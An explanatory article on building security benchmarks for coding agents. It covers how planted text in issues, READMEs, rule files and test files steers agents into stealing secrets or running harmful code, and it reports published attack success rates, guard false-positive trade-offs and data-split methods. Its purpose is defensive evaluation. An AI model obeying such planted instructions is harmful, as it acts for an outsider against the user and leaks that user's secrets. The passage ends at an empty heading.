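# Designing security benchmarks for coding agents: attack scenarios, threat classes, data splits and tests on unseen repositories

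## What an attack benchmark for coding agents measures

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read a repository (the files and history of a software project), edit those files and run commands. A programmer gives it a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a bug, and the agent carries it out largely on its own. Along the way it reads bug reports, documentation, code comments and program output, much of which comes from other people. An attacker who can write any of that text can try to steer the agent. An attack benchmark is a set of test cases that reproduce such attempts under controlled conditions, with a rule for counting how many succeed.

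Attacks on coding tools are about as new as the tools themselves. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, distinguish three generations of tools: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat assistants from 2022 to 2024, and agents since then. A programmer had to accept a bad line of code suggested by a completion tool, but an agent with command-line access can run it itself.

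### Why text in a repository can act as an instruction

The software around the model is called its harness. As *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes, a session starts when the harness combines the vendor's standing instructions, any rule files the user has installed and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. After a dozen rounds, the text may contain source code, test output and a bug report from a stranger.

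All of this reaches the model as a single stream of tokens (word fragments). Nakibly and Babo (2026) write in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give the system's instructions the highest priority and outside content the lowest, but according to Maloyan and Namiot, this reduces attacks without eliminating them.

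In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that an agent will later read while working for someone else. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the agent through its user's channel. *SkillShield* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the attack in real applications. According to the paper, an attacker can use it to delete files, gain extra privileges or install a backdoor through a coding agent.

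Repository poisoning is a related term. The attacker changes the project's own files, by getting a proposed change accepted or by taking over a contributor's account, and waits for somebody to download the project and set an agent to work on it. The two terms overlap a good deal, but a poisoned repository doesn't always need to persuade the model of anything. Zhu and colleagues planted harmful code in configuration and test files, where it runs as soon as the agent builds or tests the project. When they asked OpenAI's agent Codex to run a test suite, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of runs. The agent opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, or about 37% of all runs. In roughly one in six successful attacks, therefore, the agent never opened the file, and a better ability to ignore planted instructions could not have prevented them.

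It also matters who writes a text and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo contrast READMEs and issues on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there harms visitors. Anyone with an account can write an issue (a bug report or request), and the maintainers' agents read it, often with permission to change the project. A benchmark made only of README attacks would miss attacks on maintainers through issues.

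### One scenario, from task to verdict

An attack benchmark for coding agents is made up of scenarios. Each scenario has a repository, a legitimate task, some planted hostile content and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. The following example is invented and harmless.

The repository is a small library for handling dates. The user asks the agent to fix a bug, reported in an issue, that makes the library print the wrong day for 29 February. The scenario's designer has added a request to the contributors' guide asking automated tools to create an empty file in a folder outside the project. The guide is the carrier, the place where the hostile content sits, and the request is the payload. Creating the file stands in for a more harmful action, such as stealing a password.

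A test program copies everything into an isolated container and starts the agent. The agent reads the issue, lists the files, opens the guide to see how to run the tests, edits one function and reports that the bug is fixed. One check then looks for the empty file outside the project, and another runs tests the agent has not seen to verify whether the date is now right. Such a check is called an oracle, and it can be a program, a judge model or a person.

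If the file is there and the date is right, the benchmark records that the attack succeeded and the task was completed. A user looking only at the finished work would notice nothing wrong. If the file is absent, the benchmark records that the attack failed, but not why. The agent may have recognised the request and ignored it, or it may never have opened the guide. Running the same task without the planted request shows whether the agent could fix the bug at all.

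Zhu and colleagues used a more realistic oracle of the same type. They placed a secret in the container, recorded outgoing requests with a mock server, and counted an attack as successful only when the server received a request containing the secret.

### Three different things called security

People use "security" for at least three properties of a model that writes code. The first is whether the model refuses a malicious request, such as one for a program that secretly records keystrokes. Here the adversary is the user. The second is whether the code it writes for an ordinary request, such as a login page, is free of vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. There need not be an adversary yet. The third is whether the agent ignores instructions from an outsider whose text it happens to read. In the date library example, the user asked for something harmless and got harmless code,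 and the question is whether the agent also obeyed the outsider.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a systematic review of thirteen collections of malicious prompts, distinguishes refusal evaluation from vulnerability evaluation. Refusal evaluation scores a model's response to a request for malicious software. Vulnerability evaluation scores whether the code a model writes for a benign request contains exploitable bugs. The two need different prompts and labels, and Young and Moody complain that surveys routinely conflate them. The review excludes a benchmark of agents' resistance to prompt injection as adjacent work, which in effect makes it a third category. This boundary is not strict, since the review counts the injection prompts in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 as part of the refusal literature.

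Refusal rates from different prompt collections may not be comparable. The thirteen collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and mix different kinds of request. Young and Moody report that in one collection, models refused 40.36% of requests phrased in words but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to work on. The overall refusal rate of 28.71% therefore depends on how many of each kind the collection contains.

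A model can improve on one of these properties and get worse on a related measure. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety document that accompanies a release) reports that the model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, it refused malicious requests more reliably but also refused legitimate ones more often. Refusal scores predict injection scores poorly because a planted instruction can look like routine maintenance, and training a model to refuse requests for malware may not make it refuse such an instruction.

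The focus here is on whether coding agents obey planted instructions, and on poisoned files that cause harm when an agent runs them. Refusal tests and vulnerability tests are discussed where their methods also apply to these attacks.

### The system under test

A benchmark may test a bare model, an agent or a guard. A bare model only returns text, so a test can record at most whether its answer goes along with the attack. An agent acts, so an oracle can check what happened to files and network traffic. A guard is a separate filter, classifier or set of rules that inspects an agent's inputs or actions and can block them. When tested alone, a guard only sorts items into allowed and blocked.

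Scores do not carry over between harnesses, even when the model is the same. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses on the same set of poisoned repositories. The attack succeeded in 145 of 641 runs (22.6%) in Codex and in 49 of 636 (7.7%) in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Both agents had permission to do everything without asking, and requiring user approval might change the figures.

Attacks can also succeed more often against a model in an agent harness than against the bare model. In one of the collections that Young and Moody review, attack success was about 1.6 times higher with the harness, though that test concerned malicious requests from the user.

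The test environment can matter even more. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The claim that Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection is therefore true only of the first environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports much lower rates for a newer model, with no successes in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

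A guard and an agent need to be tested together, because their separate scores don't determine how many attacks will succeed against the combination. Suppose a guard catches 90 of 100 attacks, and 10 of the 100 succeed against the agent when it works alone. If the guard misses exactly those 10, adding it changes nothing and the attack success rate stays at 10%. If it catches all 10, the rate drops to zero.

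### Attack success, benign utility and false positives

Three rates do most of the work.

Attack success rate = attack scenarios in which the attacker reached the stated goal ÷ all attack scenarios run

Benign utility = legitimate tasks that the agent completed ÷ all legitimate tasks run

False-positive rate = harmless items that the guard blocked ÷ all harmless items that the guard inspected

The success rate in the first formula depends heavily on how the attack's "stated goal" is defined. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack also passed a concealment test. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Counting the harmful action alone could not have lowered these rates and may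 well have raised them. The rates are also per attempt, so they aren't comparable to a rate per scenario or to the chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds.

Benchmarks usually measure utility both with and without an attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents in general, compares task completion in clean runs with completion under injection, which shows whether an attack that fails to reach its goal still keeps the agent from finishing the user's task. Zhu and colleagues add the safe-useful rate, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed. They also count how often the agent warned its user, but this is a poor substitute for measuring attack success. The warning rate was 10.5% in runs with no added rule files and 14.8% in runs with ordinary skill files plus security rules, while attack success barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. The warning often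 came after the harmful code had run.

Why attack success is meaningless alone is clearest from a guard that blocks everything. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Benign utility | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a guard | 30% | 80% | no guard |
| Agent with a selective guard | 6% | 76% | 5% |
| Agent with a guard that blocks everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

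By the first column the last set-up wins. It is also equivalent to switching the agent off.

Real cases are milder and harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues describe two runs on one project. In the first, a normally worded request led the agent to make 52 tool calls and run six test commands, one of which triggered the planted code. In the second, a terse request led to 37 calls and two test commands, and the agent stopped before triggering the code because it did less work, not because it was more careful. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a test with 30 standard injection cases, attacks succeeded against Codex in 23.3% of cases and against Claude Code in 16.7%, but Claude Code also lost a substantial part of its utility. The gap is two cases, which is weak evidence that either agent is safer.

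Refusal testing has the same trade-off. The system card for Claude Opus 5, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports results for Claude Code on 61 malicious and 61 legitimate or dual-use prompts, each run ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious prompts and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. On the legitimate or dual-use prompts, Sonnet 5 succeeded 91.55% of the time and Opus 5 99.82%. Judged by refusals alone, Sonnet 5 would look like the better model, even though it failed about one in twelve permitted requests.

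A false-positive rate should specify whether it is per action or per task, because small rates add up. If a guard inspects 50 actions in a harmless task and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance that it blocks none of them is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. Real attacks are also rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. At that frequency, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of items would raise around 33,000 false alarms for each real attack. The count leaves out attacks in plainly visible text, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower. Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as harmless cases, so they don't show how far false alarms would outnumber real attacks in practice.

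### Why some scenarios have to stay unseen

People who build a guard write a rule, run the attack scenarios, see which attacks got through and adjust the rule. This is sensible engineering, but the guard's score on those scenarios is then no longer a reliable measure of how well it stops new attacks. In the extreme case, a guard could store the exact text of every attack in the collection and block only those texts. The attack success rate on that collection would be zero, but the guard would not stop any attack worded differently.

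Choosing the best of several versions of a guard by testing them on the same attacks can make it look better than it is, even if nobody memorises anything. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 50 attacks, and each version's true rate of letting attacks through is 20%. If the results were independent, the best version would typically let through about 10% by luck, and the team would report half the true rate in good faith. Versions of one guard tend to succeed and fail on the same attacks, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

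The remedy is to divide the material by use. The tuning set holds the scenarios the team may use to write rules, choose prompts, train models or set thresholds. The internal test set comes from the same collection, but nobody uses it until the final measurement. An external set comes from repositories and authors not involved in building or tuning.

Internal and external test sets detect different failures. Scenarios from one collection tend to share the same few authors, similar wording and payloads in the same sorts of file. A guard that has learned these patterns can do well on the internal test set and fail on the external one, whereas a guard that has only memorised cases will already fail on the internal set. In refusal testing, according to Young and Moody, MOCHA reports both kinds of result for models trained on part of its collection of malicious coding requests. Rejection rates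 improved by up to 36% on held-back material from MOCHA and by up to 32.4% on outside benchmarks. These are best cases, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of the typical loss, but the second figure is the relevant one for requests written outside the MOCHA project.

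## How published scenario collections were built

A held-back test set is only as varied as the collection it comes from. If one person wrote every scenario around the same few projects, an agent's performance on the held-back scenarios is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks written by anyone else. A score's meaning therefore depends on how the builders chose repositories, wrote tasks, planted hostile content and generated many cases from a few.

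CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), which Zhu and colleagues used to compare Codex and OpenCode, is the best documented of the recent collections. Five others from 2025 and 2026 were built differently at almost every step.

### Choosing the repositories

Zhu and colleagues wanted real projects that would run in a container without special hardware. They searched GitHub for the most popular projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and kept those with a build file, existing tests, and at least one closed bug report and one closed feature request. That left about ten candidates per language. The most popular projects tend to be of a few kinds, such as web frameworks and developer tools, so the team chose five per language by scoring possible selections for balance. The score gave the kind of software three times the weight of file count or lines of code. The final twenty range from a Java library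 of under 10,000 lines to keyboard firmware of nearly 1.8 million.

These filters limit what the results cover. Every project in CIPR has tests, usable issues and more than 6,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). CIPR has no week-old projects by strangers, though people use agents on those too.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started instead from the files that carry the attack. For their collection, AIShellJack, they took agent rule files (standing instructions that a programmer installs for the agent) from a popular public list. For each file, they searched GitHub for projects on the same subject and chose the most-starred project of one megabyte or less. The size limit keeps the tests manageable but excludes the large codebases on which many programmers use agents.

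*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious issue reports and used far fewer projects. It began with six legitimate issues from two Python libraries, SymPy for mathematics and requests for web traffic, according to Promptfoo's catalogue entry *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*.

Some builders write the projects themselves. *CARI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that reach the agent through a running program's responses, uses four versions of one to-do list application, in Python, Go, Java and Rust. All four have the same functions and fail in the same ways, so a difference in attack success probably comes from the language and its tools. *CARI* acknowledges that four to-do lists don't represent the variety of real repositories.

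*RepoGuardBench*, a benchmark for agents that run open-weight models on the user's own machine, combines 80 synthetic tasks, each with a fix in a single source file, with 14 hand-curated Python repairs that involve several files. In a plain average over tasks, the synthetic tasks would make up 85% of the score, which could hide how a model did on the 14 more realistic repairs.

### Writing the tasks

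In each CIPR repository the agent gets one of four tasks: install and run the project, run its tests, fix a bug reported in a real closed issue, or add a feature requested in such an issue. Zhu and colleagues also varied how the user phrases the task. They collected screenshots of people's requests to coding agents from the social networks X and Xiaohongshu, extracted 1,296 prompts and kept 635. A language model scored each prompt on twelve traits, such as vagueness, directness and typing errors, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into fifteen styles. Another model then rewrote the tasks in three of these styles: chatty and vague, very terse, and full of typos. The original neutral wording serves as a fourth style.

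Two of these steps affect how far to trust the style results. The team dropped 584 prompts, 45% of those collected, because they had fewer than five words. The benchmark's styles therefore come only from longer prompts, although very short requests are evidently common. The team also tried all fifteen styles on part of the benchmark and kept the three whose attack results differed most from those for the neutral wording. Some of the difference in such a trial is due to chance, so keeping the styles with the largest differences selects for chance as well as any real effect.

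In the main experiment, attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time with terse requests, 21.1% with chatty ones, 25.8% with neutral ones and 26.5% with those containing typos. The team's test of these differences gave p = 0.048, but it does not account for how they picked the styles, so the evidence that wording matters is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Other collections vary the user's wording less or not at all. Singh and colleagues used a single developer prompt, which left more runs for other comparisons but didn't test whether a differently worded request would change the result. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, studied agents that install a project by following its documentation. In their main tests, they gave every agent the same request with no hint about security. They then tried prompts that mentioned security, which helped only against the kind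 of danger mentioned. For example, a prompt about package versions raised detection of vulnerable versions from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

### Planting the hostile content

Real attacks are too rare to fill a benchmark, as the GitHub search by Nakibly and Babo showed, so builders write payloads themselves or borrow them from security testing.

Liu and colleagues took the 314 payloads in AIShellJack from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that organisations use to check whether their security software detects an intrusion. Each test corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the payloads cover 70 of these techniques. Using existing tests meant that no one had to invent an exploit. Attack success rates in the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot ranged from 41% to 84%.

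All 314 payloads sit in rule files and use the same template around the requested command. The commands vary widely, but a guard that recognised the template could block every payload and still miss the same commands in another setting. The collection can therefore show which of many harmful actions an agent will take, but it is a narrow test of whether a guard can recognise an unfamiliar injection.

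Borrowed tests also need screening. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which evaluates a guard that controls an agent's access to the operating system, takes its attack goals from RedCode-Exec, an older collection with 25 categories. Some of these were only minor steps in an attack, and others were merely bad programming. The paper adapted categories where possible and removed eight.

In CIPR, the attacker's only goal is to send a secret out of the container. The harmful code is either in a file the agent is likely to use or in a separate script which that file calls. The file is the build configuration for the installation task and a test file for the other three tasks. Installing a project and running its tests therefore differ in both the task and the type of file, while running tests and fixing a bug involve the same type of file.

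RepoGuardBench deliberately varies the carrier, using READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files, and combines these with five attack goals that do no real damage. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, part of a public library of model tests, has ten attacks in issues, ten in code comments, ten in READMEs and five in configuration files. Fifteen of these 35 attacks are meant to steal data, ten to run code and ten to make changes that outlast the session. Four carriers and three goals give twelve possible combinations, with an average of about three attacks each, which is enough to reveal a gross weakness but not to compare combinations.

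Bagmar and Saraf group their twelve scenarios by what misleads the agent during installation. Six involve a package's name, three its source, one a vulnerable version, one a configuration setting and one a misleading error message. The vulnerable-version scenario covers ten packages, but the configuration and error-message scenarios use a single case each, so repeated runs still test only one project for each of those two classes.

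### Crossing the factors

CIPR combines every task with every request style and every rule setting. The three rule settings are no added files, ordinary skill files (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work), and skill files plus security rules. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination in all twenty repositories with both planting methods:

4 tasks × 4 styles × 3 rule settings × 20 repositories × 2 methods = 1,920 runs

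Each combination of task, repository, style and rule was run once with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and 1,917 runs produced a usable result. Because the design is fully crossed, every task is paired with the same repositories, styles and rules, so differences between tasks can't come from an uneven mix of the other factors.

| Task | File with planted code | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
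|---|---|---|---|
| Install and run the project | build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a bug | test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |

Attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time when the agent was asked to run the tests and 8.6% of the time when it was asked to fix a bug, a ratio of 5.3 (the paper's summary gives 4.5). This is probably because a request to run the tests makes the agent execute the planted file, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests or none. A benchmark of only bug fixes, the usual tasks for testing coding agents, would have put the risk at 8.6%.

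Running the tests was also the riskiest task in the smaller comparisons with other agents and models, though not always by much. In OpenCode, attacks succeeded in 13.1% of runs (21 of 160) when the agent ran tests and 12.2% (19 of 156) when it installed the project. The rates for the two issue tasks were much lower, at 5.0% for features and 0.6% for bugs. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the rate was higher for bugs (4.6%) than for features (1.9%).

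The rule settings are flawed because 373 of the 480 skill files that Zhu and colleagues gathered from GitHub came from one repository, *everything-claude-code*. The "ordinary skills" condition therefore largely represents one author's habits. The repository is also one of the twenty projects under test, so in that project the agent may be working with instructions taken from the project itself.

Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many runs. RepoGuardBench has 94 tasks, five carriers, five goals, four model sizes and eight defences, which would take 75,200 runs to test in full. Its main experiment instead uses 2,340 runs to compare matched cases. The smallest model attempted the unsafe action in 0% of runs, compared with 22%, 58% and 83% for the three larger ones, in order of size. The smallest model may have been too weak to carry out the planted request. In the strictest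 sandbox, only 2.1% of attacks succeeded, mostly deletions of test files, so the result depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or completed actions.

### Seeds, variants and runs

IssueTrojanBench reports more runs than any of the other five collections. A seed is an independently written case, and a variant is a copy of it with different wording, format or placement. Singh and colleagues turned six seed issues into 696 variants. They combined the seeds with four categories of attack and six delivery formats, such as an issue comment or an attached PDF, and then made further small changes. They ran every variant on six pairings of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

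The 696 variants come from six seed issues, with 116 variants each, so they are not independent cases. Suppose, as an extreme example, that an agent obeys every variant of four seeds and refuses every variant of the other two. Its attack success rate is 464 out of 696, or 66.7%. If the builders had happened to pick one more resistant seed in place of a vulnerable one, the rate would have been 50%. Making another thousand variants of the same six seeds, or running them in more agents, would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of seeds.

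Real variants differ more than that, but perhaps not by much. *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (2026), a blog summary of the paper, reports a success rate of 72.2% for each of five of the six delivery formats. It also reports that changing the text's position, language, capitalisation and font size did not affect the outcome. Crossing six issues with four attack categories and six formats yields 144 cases. If the other 552 variants are small changes of this sort, almost four fifths of the collection duplicates the results of those 144 cases.

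Knowing that format hardly matters is still useful, because it keeps defenders from wasting time blocking particular formats. The kind of attack mattered much more. According to the same summary, success ranged from 24.9% for attacks that exhaust the computer's resources to 96.6% for those that install a malicious package. A few dozen independently written payloads would probably add more to this benchmark than several hundred more reformatted versions of the existing ones.

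Repeated runs of one scenario can be just as redundant. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model on twelve scenarios, one of which has two versions, making thirteen tests. Five tests use ten different packages each, with three runs per package, and the other eight use a single case with ten runs. Each combination went through 230 runs but only 58 distinct cases. The eight single-case tests gave 72 results across the nine combinations, and in 56 of them all ten runs agreed. In those 56, the last nine runs showed that the agent behaves consistently but added nothing about other attacks.

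One pair of variants in that study gave opposite results. With the model held fixed, one harness caught an untrusted package source on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs, against 9 of 30 in the comparison. When the untrusted source was an external website, the same harness caught it in 0 of 10 runs, against 10 of 10. Either variant alone would have supported a confident but wrong conclusion about which harness is safer. Researchers can use variants to find out what an agent's behaviour depends on and new seeds to test how widely a result holds.

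Published collections commonly multiply a smaller set of base cases into many variants. AgentBouncer's 340 attacks come from 17 categories, each with five slight variations and four routes of delivery. CIPR's 1,920 runs come from 80 pairs of repository and task, each in 24 versions. The number of independent cases in a collection depends on the claim being tested. CIPR has twenty for a claim about repositories in general and one for a claim about attackers' goals. Its published confidence intervals treat the runs as independent, so they are probably too narrow for claims about repositories in general.

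### Checking that each case works

Zhu and colleagues report no runs of CIPR's tasks without the planted content, so we can't tell from their results how much an unsuccessful attack disrupts the user's work. Their appendix also gives two different task success rates, 64.3% in one table and 36.8% in another, for what appear to be the same 641 runs without rule files.

CodeIPI tests each model on 35 injected samples and ten benign ones, all of them bug fixes. None of the five models refused a benign task. This is limited evidence that they rarely refuse harmless work, since a model that wrongly refused one harmless task in ten would still have about a 35% chance of refusing none of the ten.

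The benchmark's main score counts a sample as correct only if the agent resisted the attack and finished the task, which keeps a weak model from looking safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both resisted 85.7% of the injections, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 44.4% of its tasks, and its main score was 40.0%, compared with 62.2% for GPT-4o. Across all five models, resistance ranged from 68.6% to 97.1%. The agents were warned about injections, which is the default setting, so these figures don't measure the models' unaided resistance.

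Inspect Evals published these results on 9 April 2026 and five days later changed the scorer so that it also looks for leaked secrets in the output of the agent's tools. The earlier version could have missed leaks that appeared only there, so the true resistance rates may be lower than those published. A new model's results are comparable with the published table only if they come from the earlier version of the scorer.

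Bagmar and Saraf judged their runs mainly by checking the computer afterwards to see which packages the agent had installed, in which versions and from where. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. They also ran clean projects and saw no false warnings, though they describe this set as narrow. A more demanding test would have included harmless projects that look suspicious, such as one that legitimately installs packages from a company's private server.

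### Collections for secure code writing

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* presents SusVibes, one of two related benchmarks that test whether agents write secure code when nobody is attacking them. Its tasks are feature requests from real projects in which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. The preprint of December 2025 had 200 tasks, and the version in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 186. SusVibes scores need to be reported with the benchmark version, since two percentages may not refer to the same tasks.

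*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) contains 105 C and C++ tasks that reconstruct situations in which developers introduced vulnerabilities. The tasks come from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software. The benchmark includes no planted hostile instructions, so it cannot replace an injection test. However, a builder could use the same method of starting from documented mistakes to collect realistic tasks from many projects, then add attacks to them.

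### What each collection supplies

In this table, a seed is the smallest unit that a collection's builders wrote or selected separately, so the unit differs slightly between rows.

| Collection | Repositories | Seeds | Variants or runs | Classes | Benign controls | Tuning split or external set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPR, Zhu and colleagues | 20 real projects | 80 repository–task pairs | 24 versions of each, 1,920 runs | 4 tasks, 1 attack goal | none reported | neither |
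| IssueTrojanBench, Singh and colleagues | 2 real projects | 6 issues | 696 variants, 4,176 runs | 4 attack categories, 6 formats | not stated | neither stated |
| *RepoGuardBench* | number not stated | 80 synthetic and 14 curated tasks | 2,340 runs in the main experiment | 5 carriers, 5 goals | not stated | neither stated |
| AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues | 1 small project per rule file | 314 payloads in one template | number of runs not stated | 70 techniques | none among the 314 | neither stated |
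| CodeIPI, Inspect Evals | number not stated | 35 injected samples | 45 samples per model | 4 carriers, 3 goals | 10 samples | neither stated |
| Setup instructions, Bagmar and Saraf | projects written for the study | 12 scenarios, 58 cases | 230 runs per configuration | 5 | clean projects, number not stated | neither stated |

Judging by the published descriptions, none of the six supplies a tuning split or an external set. Bagmar and Saraf repeated their attacks on the JavaScript and Rust package systems, which widens the range of software, but they wrote those cases too.

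A team that wants to tune a guard on one of these collections has to make its own data split. One model is *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that detect vulnerabilities. *CheckerBench* removed duplicates and kept tasks on the same side of the split if they shared a repository, a vulnerability or a similar fix. For the attack collections, that would mean keeping all 116 variants of an IssueTrojanBench issue together.

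A second collection can serve as the external test set, but it needs to be checked for overlap with the first. The requests library is one of CIPR's twenty projects and one of IssueTrojanBench's two, so a guard tuned on all of CIPR and tested on IssueTrojanBench would already have been tuned on half of the test repositories.

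## Threat classes, class sizes and statistical uncertainty

A guard might stop nearly every attack that steals data but hardly any that install a program to run later. A single success rate would not show this difference, so benchmark builders report results by threat class, a group of scenarios that share a stated property. The property they choose determines what the results measure, and classes with more scenarios give more precise estimates.

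### What a class can describe

Suppose a stranger files a bug report on a public project and includes a request that automated tools send an access key to an outside server. A maintainer then tells an agent to fix the bug. The user's task is a bug fix, the carrier is an issue, the attacker's goal is data theft, and the only capability the attacker needs is a free account. The harm depends on what the key opens, which could be a customer database or nothing.

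Any of these five properties can define a set of classes. Carriers matter most to someone building an input filter, and goals matter most to someone deciding which actions to block. The user's task matters to programmers because in CIPR the attack success rate differed about fivefold between tasks.

Maloyan and Namiot group attackers into three levels of capability. The first can only place content, such as issues or code comments, the second can also publish tools or extensions, and the third can also intercept network traffic. CIPR fits none of these levels well, because Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change any file in the repository. Far fewer people can do that than can open an issue, so success rates from CIPR and IssueTrojanBench apply to different attackers.

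Published lists often mix these properties. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks under ten risk categories. One category, indirect prompt injection, describes a route, while another, privacy and data risk, describes a harm. The request for the access key belongs in both, and the paper discusses one benchmark, InjecAgent, under both headings. This overlap matters little in a survey of which risks researchers have covered, but in a table of success rates, the same scenario would either count twice or be assigned to one class based on someone's unstated preference.

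A mixed list also makes results hard to explain. If every rule-file scenario tries to install something permanent, a high success rate could come from the carrier or from the goal. The builder can separate the two only by adding rule-file scenarios with other goals and scenarios that attempt permanent installation through other carriers.

It is better to record each property in its own column. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 37 papers on attacks, with columns that include the attack surface, the victim, the attacker's goal, the access required and whether a person could see the payload. The columns also show gaps in the research. By the paper's count, 30 of the 37 papers cover attacks on integrity, which make the system do something it shouldn't, while four cover attacks on confidentiality and two cover attacks on availability.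 A benchmark that drew scenarios in proportion to this literature would have almost no availability attacks.

Some evidence suggests that results in one threat class are a poor guide to results in another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering three of their risk categories and measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four rankings is a small sample, and the disagreement may come from differences in the benchmarks' format and scoring rather than in risk category.

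### Borrowing classes from existing catalogues

Four catalogues are obvious places to look for classes, but each was designed for another purpose.

ATT&CK classifies what an intruder does, so it suits the actions an agent takes after obeying a payload better than the payload's text. It is also very detailed. The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. AIShellJack has only about 4.5 payloads for each technique it covers. If an agent resisted all four payloads for one technique, its true failure rate for that technique could still be above 50%. Reporting results by tactic is therefore more realistic.

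The ATT&CK catalogue also changes. According to the April 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Anyone who labels scenarios with ATT&CK should record the version, because a class may no longer exist in the version used for a later comparison.

CWE, also from MITRE, classifies software weaknesses, so it describes the flaw rather than the attacker. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, would put most of an injection benchmark in a single class, although according to the entry's notes, indirect injection may have a different root cause and need a different CWE number.

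OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, released a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and updated its Top 10 for applications built on language models in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The first three entries in the updated list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (roughly, giving an agent more power than its job requires). These entries overlap, since an agent with broad permissions that reads a poisoned README and leaks a key is an example of all three. The agentic list has the same problem. Its entries include goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The overlap does no harm in lists meant to help developers decide which risks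 to address first.

The taxonomy by Maloyan and Namiot fits coding agents best. It has three dimensions: how the attack arrives, what form it takes and whether it persists or spreads. Their threat model adds five attacker objectives and the three capability levels. They warn that a single attack may span several categories, so the scheme describes the components of attacks. The dimensions are more useful than the paper's catalogue of techniques, which has 42 entries according to the abstract and 31 according to the introduction.

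| Source | What it classifies | Best use in a benchmark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | intruders' tactics and techniques | labelling what a payload does | far too many techniques for separate rates |
| CWE | weaknesses in software | labelling the flaw an attack exploits | one main entry for prompt injection |
| OWASP lists | risks, in order of priority | checking for neglected risks | routes, harms and design faults overlap |
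| Maloyan and Namiot | delivery, form and spread of attacks, plus objectives and capabilities | separate columns for each property | too many combinations to fill |

The last drawback is the number of combinations. Three delivery routes, three forms, three kinds of spread, five objectives and three capability levels make 405, more than the number of independent cases in most collections. A builder can pick one property, or at most two, for the main results and use the other labels to check whether another property explains those results.

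### Testing the labels

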